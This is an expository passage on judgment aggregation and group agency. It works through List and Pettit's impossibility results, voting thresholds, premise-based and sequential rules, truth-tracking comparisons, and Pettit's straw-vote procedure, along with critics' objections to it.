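A group could keep majority voting and give up universal domain if it could rely on its members never to disagree in ways that make the majority's judgments inconsistent. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a favourable pattern called unidimensional alignment, in which the members can be ordered from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.

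With an odd number of members in line, any majority grouped at one end includes the person in the middle. The group's judgments therefore match the middle member's, and are consistent if that member's are. A different person may be in the middle when the group considers a different set of questions, so the middle member is not a dictator.

An ordinary political spectrum is not enough to guarantee that issue-by-issue voting gives consistent results. In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives the example of the French Constituent Assembly, which debated in 1789 whether to have two legislative chambers. List relies on the political theorist Jon Elster, who says the Assembly had three factions of roughly equal size. The reactionaries on the right thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, and opposed them because they wanted it to fall. The radicals on the left wanted stability but thought two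 chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates wanted stability and thought two chambers would provide it. Most of the Assembly therefore wanted stability, and most thought two chambers would bring it, yet most opposed having two chambers.

The factions had an obvious order from left to right, and the supporters of each premise were together on one side. But the supporters of two chambers had opponents on both sides, so the alignment failed. The Assembly avoided an open contradiction by voting only on the number of chambers.

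Discussion may align members' opinions. List reports some evidence of this from his work with colleagues, but an organisation can't rely on it, especially where members' interests conflict.

List and Pettit also consider relaxing anonymity. In many companies, the directors have the authority to step in when members' views would lead to a contradiction, and shareholders can revolt if the directors misuse it. But this is no longer issue-by-issue voting, because whether the directors decide a proposition depends on how members voted on other propositions.

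### Raising the threshold

If a group is willing to leave some questions open, it can guarantee consistency by requiring more than a simple majority. Let k be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. A group that accepts a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept it will never contradict itself.

Suppose such a group accepted k propositions that could not all be true. For each proposition, fewer than 1/k of the members would have failed to accept it. Even if these were different people each time, together they would be less than the whole group, so at least one member would have accepted all k propositions. That member would be inconsistent, but the theorem assumes that every member is consistent. For p, q and p-and-q, k is 3, so the group needs a majority of more than two-thirds.

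List and Pettit set k equal to the number of propositions the group votes on, counting each proposition and its negation as one. Dietrich and List later showed, in work on quota rules, that k need only be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set, and that no lower threshold guarantees consistency if the group uses the same one for every proposition. If a party votes on p, q, p-and-q and twenty unrelated motions, it needs the votes of more than 22/23 of its members under the earlier formula, but only slightly more than two-thirds under the later one. Longer arguments still need higher thresholds. If a conclusion depends on ten premises, k is 11, and a group of 100 needs 91 votes to accept any proposition.

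Suppose a party of ten votes on the tax cut (p) and the rise in defence spending (q). Seven members accept p, seven accept q, and four accept both. Three accept only p and three accept only q, so six accept not-(p-and-q). A majority of more than two-thirds requires at least seven votes.

| Votes needed | The party accepts | Consistent | Complete | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | p, q, not-(p-and-q) | no | yes | no |
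| 7 (over two-thirds) | p, q | yes | no | no |
| 7, then add whatever follows | p, q, p-and-q | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 (unanimity) | nothing | yes | no | yes |

Raising the threshold by a single vote removes the contradiction, but leaves the party with no view on whether to do both.

The party could decide to accept anything that follows from what it has already accepted. List and Pettit show that this rule always gives consistent and closed judgments. But it gives up systematicity, because the party would accept p-and-q with four votes in favour while not accepting its negation, which has six. It also doesn't always give complete judgments. If only six members had accepted p, the party would have had no view on the tax cut.

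High thresholds avoid dictatorship partly because they make it harder to accept a proposition than not to accept it. In *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, Dietrich and List (2007) dropped most of the usual demands and required only that the members' judgments and the group's be consistent. They still found that, on agendas with mild logical connections, any rule that is neutral between accepting and rejecting each proposition makes one member a dictator.

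### Closure and the power of veto

Closure can fail under almost any threshold short of unanimity. If nine of the ten members accept p and nine accept q, but the dissenters are different people, only eight accept both. A party that required nine votes would then accept p and q but not p-and-q. Dietrich and List prove that, when a group uses the same threshold for every proposition and the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more, only unanimity guarantees closure. Unanimity works because each member's own judgments are closed, so if all ten accept p and all ten accept q, all ten accept p-and-q.

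The drawback is that the group rarely decides anything. List considers ten people who each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about a proposition. If the proposition is true, all ten will accept it only about 0.6 per cent of the time. He mentions the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers as bodies whose strict consensus requirements often force them to suspend judgment.

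The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that a group need not judge every issue, and called completeness, the requirement that it do so, a "strong and unnatural assumption". But his own theorem showed that even without completeness, if the agenda is rich enough and the group's judgments must satisfy consistency and closure, the group accepts whatever a fixed set of its members all accept.

Dietrich and List (2006) strengthened this result in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*. They required closure without separately requiring consistency, and assumed that when all members hold the same judgments, the group adopts them. For systematic rules, the agenda of p, q and p-and-q is enough to make the group an oligarchy, accepting exactly the propositions that all the oligarchs accept.

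The argument about overlapping coalitions explains why. Closure alone implies that the overlap of two winning coalitions wins, and that a winning coalition still wins when members are added. If a winning coalition accepts p-and-q while a larger one accepts p, the group has to accept p. So the winning coalitions are all those that contain one particular set of people, the oligarchs. The earlier argument needed completeness only to show that this set has a single member, so without completeness the set can be any size.

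Suppose a party's three founders are its oligarchs. When they agree, the party adopts their view, whatever the other members think. When one of them dissents, the party takes no position, even if every other member disagrees with the dissenter. Adding anonymity makes every member an oligarch, which is the unanimity rule again. Adding completeness reduces the oligarchs to one dictator.

For agendas connected by chains of inferences in every direction, independence leads to the same conclusion without systematicity. Rankings of three or more options are one example. Another is Kasher and Rubinstein's problem, in which three or more people decide which of them belong to some social group, given that some do and some do not. Even if they may leave some people's membership undecided, they need oligarchs to keep their judgments closed. Letting members leave questions open too doesn't help, because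 Dietrich and List prove matching results for members whose own judgments are consistent and closed but incomplete.

A group that wants issue-by-issue voting without a dictator or a set of vetoes can give up closure and use a high threshold. How much it loses depends on how it uses its judgments. A missing consequence may do no harm if a court only has to announce which principles most of its judges strongly support, but it matters more to ministers who have to draw up a budget.

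### The procedures that remain

Dietrich and List regard their dictatorship theorems mainly as a guide to which conditions a group must relax, and List says that the results do not rule out coherent groups. For example, suppose a group has three members and its agenda is p, q and p-and-q. For each of the 64 possible combinations of the members' opinions, a procedure can give the group any of four consistent positions. There are therefore 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, procedures that always produce complete and consistent judgments.

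Most of these rules are absurd and match the group's judgments to the members' opinions more or less at random. Only three are systematic, and each makes one of the three members a dictator. If each proposition may have its own rule, and the group must respect unanimous opinion on every proposition, there are seven, one for each set of members that could hold a veto over p, q and p-and-q. To use any other rule, the group must either let votes on one proposition affect its judgment on another or sometimes overrule a unanimous opinion.

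## Voices produced by a fixed rule

Suppose the three judges in the contract case always vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and then deduce the verdict. Their court will never contradict itself. It escapes the impossibility theorems because its judgment on liability depends on what the judges think about two other propositions. A group that follows a suitable rule of this kind might be rational without ever discussing its conflicts, since the members only have to state their opinions and someone can then apply the rule.

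### Depending on whole sets of judgments

List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition must, in general, depend on its members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions, not only on what they think about that one.

If the court in the contract case votes on the premises, it finds the defendant liable, although only Judge 1 agrees with that verdict. Suppose Judges 2 and 3 now reject both premises. Their opinions on liability stay the same, because they already thought the defendant should win. But both premises now lose by two votes to one, and the court finds for the defendant. The verdict therefore depends on more than what each judge thinks about liability.

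Someone who knew the rule and the judges' opinions on all three propositions could work out the group's judgments exactly. List and Pettit therefore see nothing mysterious in group agency, because a group's judgments still depend entirely on its members.

### The rules applied to one court

The table shows the judgments that several rules give when Judge 1 accepts both premises, Judge 2 accepts only the contract and Judge 3 accepts only the breach.

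| Rule | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no judgment | no judgment | no |
| Sequential priority, liability last | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential priority, breach last | yes | no | no |
| Sequential priority, contract last | no | yes | no |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie |
| Local thresholds | no judgment | no judgment | no judgment |

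Under the premise-based rule, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and accepts whatever follows. This suits a court, because the law picks out the premises. Other groups have to choose their own, and some choices leave issues undecided. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that the group's judgments are sure to be complete only if every possible result of the votes on the premises settles every conclusion. Suppose a party treats "we will cut taxes" and "we will both cut taxes and raise defence spending" as its premises. If it rejects both, it has no view on defence spending. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) adds that it can be computationally hard to tell whether the rule will always give a group a single set of judgments.

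List also describes a distributed version of the rule, in which members vote only on the premises they specialise in. If Judge 1 alone decides whether there was a contract and Judge 2 alone decides whether there was a breach, the court finds a contract but no breach, and the defendant wins.

Under the conclusion-based rule, the judges vote only on liability, so the defendant wins by two votes to one. The court then has no view on the contract or the breach. The verdict alone may be enough to settle a lawsuit, but it would give no guidance to ministers who had to act on the premises.

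A group that makes its decisions over months can use sequential priority, which *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) calls "priority-to-the-past". The group considers propositions one at a time and votes on each, unless its earlier judgments already imply an answer. In that case it accepts the implied answer, whatever its members now think. The group stays consistent because it never accepts anything that conflicts with its earlier judgments.

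In the contract case, any two of the majority's judgments are consistent but together contradict the third. The court therefore follows the majority on the first two questions it considers and goes against it on the last. If breach comes last, the court has already accepted the contract and rejected liability, so it must deny the breach, although two of the three judges believe there was one. When the premises come first, sequential priority gives the same result as the premise-based rule.

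Under a distance-based rule, the group adopts the consistent position that is closest overall to its members' positions. One common measure, the Hamming distance, counts the propositions on which two positions differ. For example, judges 1 and 2 disagree about the breach and about liability, so the distance between their positions is 2. The next table shows the distance from each judge's position to each position the court could adopt.

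| Position | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Breach only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The judges' own positions tie, so the court needs a way to break the tie. If the majority's judgments had been consistent, the rule would have produced them, because siding with the majority on every proposition minimizes the total distance.

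Cariani (2015) notes in *Local Supermajorities* that distance-based rules are typically very difficult to compute and depend on the language in which the group frames its questions. A group that judges 30 logically independent propositions has more than a billion consistent positions to compare. To see how framing can matter, suppose the court must also say whether the defendant owes compensation, and everyone agrees that compensation is owed exactly when the defendant is liable. Liability now in effect counts twice, so the total distance for finding the defendant liable rises to 6, while the totals for "contract only" and "breach only" rise to 5. The defendant now wins, although no judge has changed their mind.

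Cariani proposes a more flexible kind of supermajority voting. A fixed threshold of more than two-thirds would keep the judges consistent, but Cariani thinks such thresholds are too cautious. If 60 per cent of a group accept p, q and p-and-q, and the other 40 per cent reject all three, the group would make no judgment, even though most of its members agree on all three. Cariani would set the threshold after looking at the votes. Under the simpler of his two rules, the group uses the lowest threshold, from one half upwards, at which the propositions it accepts are consistent. The group in this example would therefore adopt the view of the 60 per cent.

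Suppose instead that three of seven members accept both p and q, two accept only p and two accept only q. Both p and q have five votes, and not-(p-and-q) has four. Requiring four votes would produce a contradiction, so the group requires five. It accepts p and q but makes no judgment on p-and-q. Under Cariani's stricter rule, which also demands closure, the group would accept nothing.

Neither version helps the three judges. The contract, the breach and the denial of liability each have two votes, so any threshold admits either all three or none, and the court is left with no judgments. Cariani concedes that this may be a bad result, depending on what the group needs its judgments for.

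### Which rules find the truth

Several of these rules guarantee consistency, so theorists have also compared how often they lead to true conclusions. This comparison makes sense only for issues that have a true answer. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) assumes that every issue has one, independent of what the members think. That assumption is reasonable for whether someone broke a contract, but less reasonable for whether a party should want lower taxes.

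Suppose each of the three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, and that all these judgments are independent. The chance that all three are right about a given premise is 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441, so the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time.

If both premises are true, a court using the premise-based rule reaches the right verdict only when a majority is right about each premise, which happens about 61 per cent of the time (0.784 × 0.784). Under the conclusion-based rule, each judge votes for liability only if they accept both premises, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The chance that at least two judges do so is also about 49 per cent.

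The conclusion-based rule does better if there was a contract but no breach. A judge votes for liability only by being right about the contract and wrong about the breach, which happens 21 per cent of the time, so the majority reaches the right verdict about 89 per cent of the time. Under the premise-based rule, the court goes wrong when a majority is right about the contract and a majority is wrong about the breach. This happens about 17 per cent of the time (0.784 × 0.216), so the court is right about 83 per cent of the time.

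| True premises | Premise-based: right verdict | Conclusion-based: right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

If each premise is as likely to be true as false, independently of the other, both rules are right about 81 per cent of the time overall. The choice between them then depends on which mistake is worse. The conclusion-based rule protects innocent defendants better, while the premise-based rule more often catches those who did break a contract.

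Some of these correct verdicts rest on mistakes. If there was a contract but no breach, the court may clear the defendant because it wrongly believes there was no contract. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, distinguish reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it for any reasons. They show that the premise-based rule is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. It is usually also better at reaching the truth for any reasons, though the conclusion-based rule is sometimes better. In the example, the premise-based court has a 61 per cent chance of being right about both premises, whichever of them are true, while the chance that at least two judges are each right about both is only 49 per cent. Being right about the premises matters more to a group agent than to a court that will never see the parties again, because the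 group's members may later act on those premises.

The premise-based rule looks even better in larger groups. With 101 members who are each right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right about both premises. If both are true, the conclusion-based rule gives the right answer only about 42 per cent of the time. That figure falls towards zero as the group grows, because members who are right about each premise less than about 71 per cent of the time will reject a true conclusion more often than not.

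Specialisation can improve on this. List considers 20 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time about each of two premises. If they all vote on both, the majority gets each premise right about 76 per cent of the time. If they split into two groups of ten, one for each premise, and this focus raises individual accuracy to 70 per cent, the figure rises to about 85 per cent. The chance of getting both premises right goes from about 57 to 72 per cent, even though half as many people vote on each. With 50 people who start at 60 per cent, specialisation makes the group more accurate if it raises individual accuracy to just 64 per cent.

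All these figures assume independent judgments. If the judges all trust the same mistaken witness, adding more judges will not help much.

### The case for a rule

A group that adopts a fixed rule can know how it will resolve a conflict before the conflict arises. Anyone who sees the votes can check the result, so a chair who dislikes it can't quietly replace it. This makes it easier for members to accept a judgment they voted against, and easier for outsiders to find out why the group reached it.

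A rule also requires little of the members. Under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based rules, they could vote by post without knowing how anyone else had voted or what the group had decided before. Sequential priority requires a record of earlier judgments, but a clerk could keep it and announce when those judgments had already settled a question. For a large organisation whose members rarely meet, a rule has a considerable advantage over reasoning together about every conflict.

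### Order and evidence

Pettit objects that sequential priority makes a group's judgments depend on the order in which questions happen to arise. List adapts one of Pettit's examples, in which three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health and defence, and on whether to raise taxes. All three members oppose a tax rise but agree that the three spending increases together would require one. Each member supports a different two of the increases, so each increase has majority support.

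If the tax question comes up in January, the government rules out a tax rise. It then approves more money for education and health, and has to reject the defence increase that most of its members want. If the spending questions come first, the government approves all three increases and must then approve a tax rise that every member opposes. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so a chair who cares most about defence could get that increase by leaving taxes until last.

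Pettit also objects that the rule can force a group to deny something it knows to be true. Suppose a group's earlier judgments imply that e=mc² is false. Under sequential priority, the group must reject the equation, even if all its members know it is true. Giving up one of the earlier judgments would be sensible, but the rule doesn't allow it. The group would remain consistent but fail Pettit's requirement that an agent's attitudes fit the evidence.

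The premise-based rule has a similar weakness. People sometimes learn that a premise is false by seeing that it leads to an absurd conclusion, but a group using this rule reasons only from premises to conclusions. A distance-based rule lets members' opinions about the conclusion count against the premises. But it only counts the propositions on which members differ, so it gives a well-established law of physics no more weight than a guess about next year's sales.

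One reply is that order matters less often than these examples suggest. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory judgments only if the group's initial judgments, such as its majority votes, are inconsistent. The same can happen to an individual. Someone might be inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that this rules out compulsory national service, but also that national service reduces crime and that this would justify it. They will reject national service if they start with freedom and accept it if they start with crime. They could avoid this by making their own opinions consistent, but a group can't rely on its members doing the same, since each member's opinions may already be consistent.

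List's suggestions for avoiding the problem are also ways around the impossibility theorems, and they have the same drawbacks. The group can rely on its members' opinions lining up from left to right, let one consistent member decide everything, or require more than a simple majority. A high enough threshold prevents contradictory judgments when the questions are taken in different orders, but unless the group requires unanimity, the order may still affect which questions it leaves open.

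In the party of ten that requires seven votes, seven members want a tax cut, seven want higher defence spending and four want both. If the party first votes on whether to do both, neither yes nor no gets seven votes, so it leaves that question open and then approves each policy separately. If it approves the two policies first, those decisions imply that it will do both. The order of the votes determines whether the party has a view on doing both, but neither order leads it to decide against doing both.

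List also suggests that the order need not be chronological. A group could put its most fundamental or best-supported propositions first. A group that ranked established physics above its other opinions would accept e=mc² and reject whatever conflicted with it. This answers Pettit's example, but somebody has to decide which propositions deserve priority, and new evidence may show that the ranking was wrong. If the group revises the ranking whenever it gives a bad result, the rule alone no longer determines what the group accepts.

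Ranking propositions by the size of their majorities would avoid leaving the order to anyone's judgment. In the government example, the unanimous opposition to a tax rise would come first, so the government could never approve one. But the three spending increases would tie with two votes each, and their order would determine which one was rejected. The ranking would also fail to protect a truth that only a few experts knew.

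Groups sometimes have good reasons to let earlier decisions bind later ones. List mentions legal precedent, the cost of reversing a decision and the credibility a government loses by breaking its promises. These reasons are stronger for intentions than for beliefs. A government may be right to keep an expensive promise because others have relied on it, but it should not go on believing a false theory just because it once accepted it. Pettit's objection is therefore most damaging where sequential priority governs what a group believes. He proposes instead that the members decide, case by case, which of the conflicting judgments to revise.

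### Whether the group's attitudes are reducible to its members'

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that we can't identify a group's attitudes unless a rule determines them. We can learn what a person intends by asking them, without knowing anything about their brain. A group can't tell us this way, because only individuals can speak and they have no inner access to the group's mind. Flanagan concludes that we must work out what the group intends from its members' attitudes, which requires knowing the rule that connects the two. If seven of eleven directors vote to build a factory, we can say that the company intends to build it only if we know that a majority of the directors is enough.

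Flanagan calls such attitudes reducible to the members' attitudes, in opposition to List and Pettit, who have argued that some of a rational group's attitudes are not reducible. The dispute is partly about what reduction requires. When a court uses the premise-based rule, the rule and the judges' opinions completely determine its finding of liability, so the finding is reducible in Flanagan's sense. But nobody could infer the finding from the judges' opinions about liability alone, which were two to one against. List and Pettit's claim about whole sets of judgments is compatible with the finding being fully determined, and it explains why the opinions about liability are not enough to infer it.

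Pettit could also reply that a company's voice dictates its intentions, so outsiders can learn them from an announcement without knowing how the directors voted. They would still need to know that the spokesperson had the authority to speak for the company. Flanagan could treat that authority as one more rule, under which the spokesperson's statements count as the group's attitudes because the members accept them.

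The same argument applies to Pettit's proposal that members vote on which of their conflicting judgments to revise. Flanagan interprets this as another rule, under which the group's final judgment depends on its members' opinions about what to revise. Unlike the premise-based rule, this one uses opinions that members form after seeing the particular conflict, so members can consider how good the evidence is on each side.

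## A voice the members construct by reasoning together

When a group follows a fixed rule, whoever chose the rule decided in advance how to deal with conflicts. Pettit would rather have the members look at each conflict when it comes up and decide which judgment to give up.

### Being rational and reasoning

Pettit's argument for this in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007) relies on a distinction between being rational and reasoning. The robot that sets bottles upright owes its rationality to its designers and can do nothing to improve its own performance. By contrast, a person who believes p and believes q can ask whether the two propositions are consistent, and give up one of them on concluding that they are not. For Pettit, reasoning is an intentional activity of this kind, which aims to make one's attitudes more rational.

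Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making* explains how, on Pettit's account, language lets people regulate their attitudes. Once people can put a thought into a sentence, they can ask whether it has good evidence behind it or contradicts something else they believe. Townsend finds two other ways of regulating attitudes in Pettit's account. People can do research, as a newcomer to Austria might read the papers to form better beliefs about its politics. They can also use self-control. For example, someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, but keeps losing that belief, might start shopping where no meat is sold.

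A group can be rational without reasoning. If a company's founder gave it a good premise-based rule, it might stay consistent for decades, much as the robot does. Pettit claims, however, that a group will not be reliably rational unless it can also reason.

### The argument for feedback

The argument begins with the fact that a lasting group faces questions whose answers bear on one another, as the party did when it took up taxes in January and defence in June. The next premise is that the group needs settled judgments to act. Pettit had written in 2003 that a group that kept going back on its decisions would not be "an effective or credible promoter of its assumed purpose", and would lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.

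The third premise concerns procedures without feedback, in which members don't reconsider the group's judgments in light of the record of what it already believes and intends. Issue-by-issue voting can lead to contradictions, and sequential priority can commit the group to something the evidence is against. Pettit concludes that members need feedback to avoid both problems, which means they must be able to see the record and be free to change it.

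Some procedures without feedback seem to be counterexamples to the third premise. High voting thresholds avoid both problems, but they leave too many questions open for a group that needs settled judgments. A distance-based rule is a harder case, and Pettit's best reply is that the rule ignores how good the evidence for each opinion is. The third premise is therefore the claim that no one can write a rule in advance that will weigh the evidence properly in every conflict, and it is not a theorem.

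Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, doubts that evidence matters in the way Pettit suggests, at least in one standard example. A university committee must award tenure if and only if the candidate is excellent in research, teaching and service. Szigeti argues that if the committee could consider further evidence about whether to award tenure, the three criteria would no longer settle the question, even though the rules require them to.

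The objection works for tenure because nothing else can make a candidate qualify under those rules, but it fails when people can check a conclusion directly. Suppose a shop's managers accept that 100 coats arrived and 60 have left, which implies that 40 remain. If someone then counts only 25, the managers have good reason to doubt one of the first two figures while still accepting the arithmetic.

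### The straw vote in ten steps

A straw vote is a vote that doesn't bind the group. Pettit's 2007 article builds a ten-step procedure around it, which Szigeti quotes in full:

1. The members take a majority vote on each issue as it comes up, and keep a record of the results.
2. They check each new result against the record.
3. If there is an inconsistency, they treat the new judgment and the earlier ones it conflicts with as open to reversal.
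4. They identify the judgments that cause the problem and ask how to resolve it.
5. They vote on which of these judgments it would be best to revise.
6. They vote again on how the group should judge that proposition.
7. If this vote reverses the earlier judgment, the group adopts the new one.
8. If it does not, they go back to step 3.
9. If they seem to have no prospect of success, they try to quarantine the inconsistency, along with the decisions it affects, so that it causes no trouble elsewhere.
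10. If they can't quarantine it, perhaps because those decisions are too important, they admit defeat on the issues and may even have to disband.

In the example of the tenure committee, let p be "the research is excellent", q "the teaching is excellent" and r "the service is excellent". The committee votes on one criterion at a time and then on tenure, which requires p-and-q-and-r.

| | p: research | q: teaching | r: service | p-and-q-and-r: tenure |
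|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first three votes are consistent, but the fourth conflicts with the three combined. The members have to check the whole record to find the conflict, because any three of the four majority judgments are consistent. A clerk who compared the new vote with each earlier vote separately would find nothing wrong.

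At step 5, A is likely to say that the committee was wrong about research, B about teaching, and C about service. Each proposal gets one vote. Suppose the chair breaks the tie by choosing service. If everyone votes at step 6 as they did before, service passes again by two votes to one, and the committee goes back to step 3. The same thing will happen whichever judgment it reconsiders, unless somebody votes differently.

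One changed vote can reverse the committee's judgment on any of the three criteria, but reversing its judgment on tenure takes two, since all three members oppose it. Suppose A rereads the file and decides that the candidate's service is good but not excellent. The committee now accepts p and q, rejects r and refuses tenure, and these judgments are consistent.

The question in step 6 is how the group should judge the proposition, so A could also vote against it while still believing that the service is excellent, in order to give the committee a position it can defend. The candidate might reasonably object to losing a job over poor service when two of the three members thought it was excellent.

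If nobody changes their vote, the committee can try to quarantine the conflict, for instance by refusing tenure without giving reasons and agreeing never to use its findings about this candidate as a standard for anyone else. This could work because the conflict concerns one person. The party that promised a tax cut and more money for defence could not do the same, because every other minister's budget depends on how the party resolves its conflict.

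If the members admit defeat, the group has no view on the disputed questions, so its judgments are incomplete. High voting thresholds also leave questions open, but they do so whenever support falls short, while the straw vote does so only when the members have tried and failed to remove an inconsistency.

### A shorter version and its variants

Pettit's 2023 version has five steps. The members vote on an issue and check the result against their earlier votes. If it is consistent, they adopt it provisionally. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and reject one or more of them. They choose which to reject by discussion rather than by separate votes on where to revise and how. This version also leaves out quarantine. If nobody is willing to revise, the members have failed as a group and may have to dissolve it. That seems too severe for most real groups, since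 a university department that can't agree about one candidate can still teach its students.

Pettit suggests that a committee could do the checking for the members, comparing each vote with the record and calling for reconsideration when it finds a conflict. This would make feedback practical for a large organisation, where most members will never read the minutes. The group could also let the committee recommend or even impose a revision. A committee that imposes revisions can guarantee an answer, provided it can agree on one, but the members have less control over the group's judgments.

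O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, raises a difficulty about choosing experts that also applies to choosing such a committee. The paper cites evidence that people who know little about a subject are bad at recognising who knows more, so a majority vote is an unreliable way to pick experts. The difficulty is less serious if the committee only looks for inconsistencies, because anyone can confirm an inconsistency once the committee has pointed it out. But deciding which judgment to give up takes knowledge of the subject.

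In another variant, the committee lists the consistent packages of judgments and the members choose among them. The tenure case has eight packages. Each further independent criterion doubles the number, so ten criteria would produce 1,024. If one package wins, the group's judgments are certain to be consistent and complete. But A, B and C hold three different packages, and if each votes for their own, the result is a three-way tie. If they compare the packages two at a time, their preferences may form a Condorcet cycle, in which every package loses to some other.

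### Why the mind is the group's own

Pettit calls the result a constructed voice, unlike the ready-made voices of a spokesperson or a majority. When the majority's judgments are inconsistent, the group has to depart from them on at least one proposition. There are usually several consistent positions available, so the members have a relatively free choice. Pettit concludes that such a group makes up its mind as it goes along and has a mind of its own.

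The straw vote lets the judges choose between consistent positions, while a fixed rule leaves them no choice. Both can overrule a majority, as the premise-based rule shows. The departure from the majority may be temporary, because if A sincerely changes opinion about the candidate's service, a majority will again support everything the committee accepts.

How the members reached the committee's position is a better reason to call it the committee's own. A, B and C each had consistent beliefs from the start, but A reopened the file because the committee's judgments didn't fit together. As Pettit stresses, the members are still in control, because the committee's position changes only when they change it.

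### Whether the members can create the agent

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) argues that if a group becomes an agent by reasoning, Pettit has no good account of who does the reasoning before the agent exists. A mere collection of people has no need to be consistent, and a group that can work on its own consistency seems to be an agent already.

Townsend first considers why inconsistency should trouble people who are not yet a group agent. A television station asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want the diving, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The majority's wishes are inconsistent, but this is not a problem for the viewers, because they have only disagreed with one another. It would become a problem for them if they pooled their money and bought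 the station.

The difference is that the owners would share a purpose. Pettit explains this through joint intentions, without assuming a group agent. Each person intends that they promote some purpose together and intends to do their own part. Each forms these intentions because they believe the others have formed similar ones, and all of them are aware of this. People with a joint intention have reason to worry about contradictions that would defeat it. Townsend accepts that this explains why they would want to become a group agent, but denies that it explains how they could become one.

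People can do something jointly only if each of them can intend to play a part in it. Townsend imagines someone who wants to discover by accident that their partner is having an affair. They can hope for this but can't intend it, because anything they did to bring it about would stop the discovery from being an accident. Townsend thinks collective reasoning is similar. People who think on a group's behalf are working as parts of the group's machinery, and they can't intend to do that as individual agents. Setting up a procedure and letting it produce the reasoning doesn't help either. When a person reasons, the person does it, not some part of their brain. If groups are like people in this respect, the group itself must carry out the straw vote, so it must already exist.

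The comparison with an accidental discovery is unconvincing, because every step in a straw vote can be intentional. When A votes against the candidate's service to remove an inconsistency, A knows what the vote is for. The members also don't need to be a group agent before they begin. People who share a purpose can agree to vote, keep a record and check it, although at their first meeting there is no record to check. On Pettit's definition, they become a group agent when they are organised to keep correcting their judgments and acting on them across a range of circumstances, and they can start organising themselves before they reach that point.

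A group is self-organising if its own members set up its procedures, and self-governing if its members use those procedures to find and correct its mistakes. If a university administrator wrote the tenure committee's rules, including a straw vote, before appointing anyone to it, the committee would govern itself without having organised itself. Circularity threatens only groups that both organise and govern themselves, such as a club founded by its first members.

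A related worry is that the group would need a good procedure for choosing its procedure. O'Madagain raises this about sequential priority. To choose the order of its questions on principle, a group must argue for some principle, and it will then need an order for the connected parts of that argument. Szigeti finds a similar regress in the idea that a group is rational only if it used the premise-based rule to choose the premise-based rule. The straw vote needs no fixed order, but the members still have to adopt it somehow. O'Madagain suggests that groups are no worse off here than individuals, because a person's chain of reasons also has to end somewhere. A straw vote also has the advantage that members can later use it to reconsider how they began.

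Townsend tentatively proposes a different solution, which draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. To become a good chess player, someone has to play well enough to be accepted by the players they regard as good, and just deciding to be one isn't enough. Similarly, the members of a group might jointly ask a wider community to recognise the group as an agent, and it would become one when the community agreed. Such recognition helps explain how a company comes to have creditors and customers who rely on its word. But a secret society unknown to outsiders could still keep a consistent record and act on it, so a group doesn't seem to need recognition to be an agent in the sense that the robot is one.

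### Whether the group reasons or only its members

Szigeti accepts that a group's judgments can be irrational even when every member is rational, but denies that groups reason. When the tenure committee finds an inconsistency, A gains a reason to reconsider the vote on service. Szigeti calls this a group-regarding reason, because A has it only as someone who cares about the committee's aims, but it is still A's reason. In the same way, whether I have a reason to lift one end of a stretcher depends on whether someone will lift the other, but the reason is mine. If the members' group-regarding reasons explain everything that happens in a straw vote, we don't need to suppose that the group reasons too.

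Szigeti also argues that the idea of a reason belonging only to a group is incoherent. Reasons guide actions, and only individuals act, so any reason that guides what a group does must be a reason for at least one individual. Pettit accepts that individuals do everything a group agent does, so it is hard to see how he could reject the conclusion.

He may not need to. If a company signs a contract when its members sign on its behalf, then it also checks its record when its members check on its behalf. Szigeti would reject even the claim about contracts, because he denies that groups are agents in this strong sense. His argument is therefore no more damaging to group reasoning than to group action, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that companies sign contracts.

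A group that monitors itself still differs from one that merely happens to have a conscientious member. If one member of the tenure committee always rereads the minutes, and the contradictions return when she retires, then she, rather than the committee, was doing the monitoring. But if the committee has a secretary whose job is to compare each vote with the record, and fills the post whenever it falls vacant, it will keep finding its contradictions even as its members change. A spokesperson's office differs from a particular spokesperson in the same way, because it survives changes of personnel. But Szigeti is right that the secretary's report will change nothing unless it gives some member a reason to vote differently.

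### Pooling reasons instead of votes

A straw vote may make a group's judgments consistent without giving the group any reasons for them. O'Madagain imagines a panel voting on whether a measles vaccine causes autism. One member votes yes because it is Tuesday. The record would show the vote but not the reason. Members' reasons may also contradict one another even when their votes agree.

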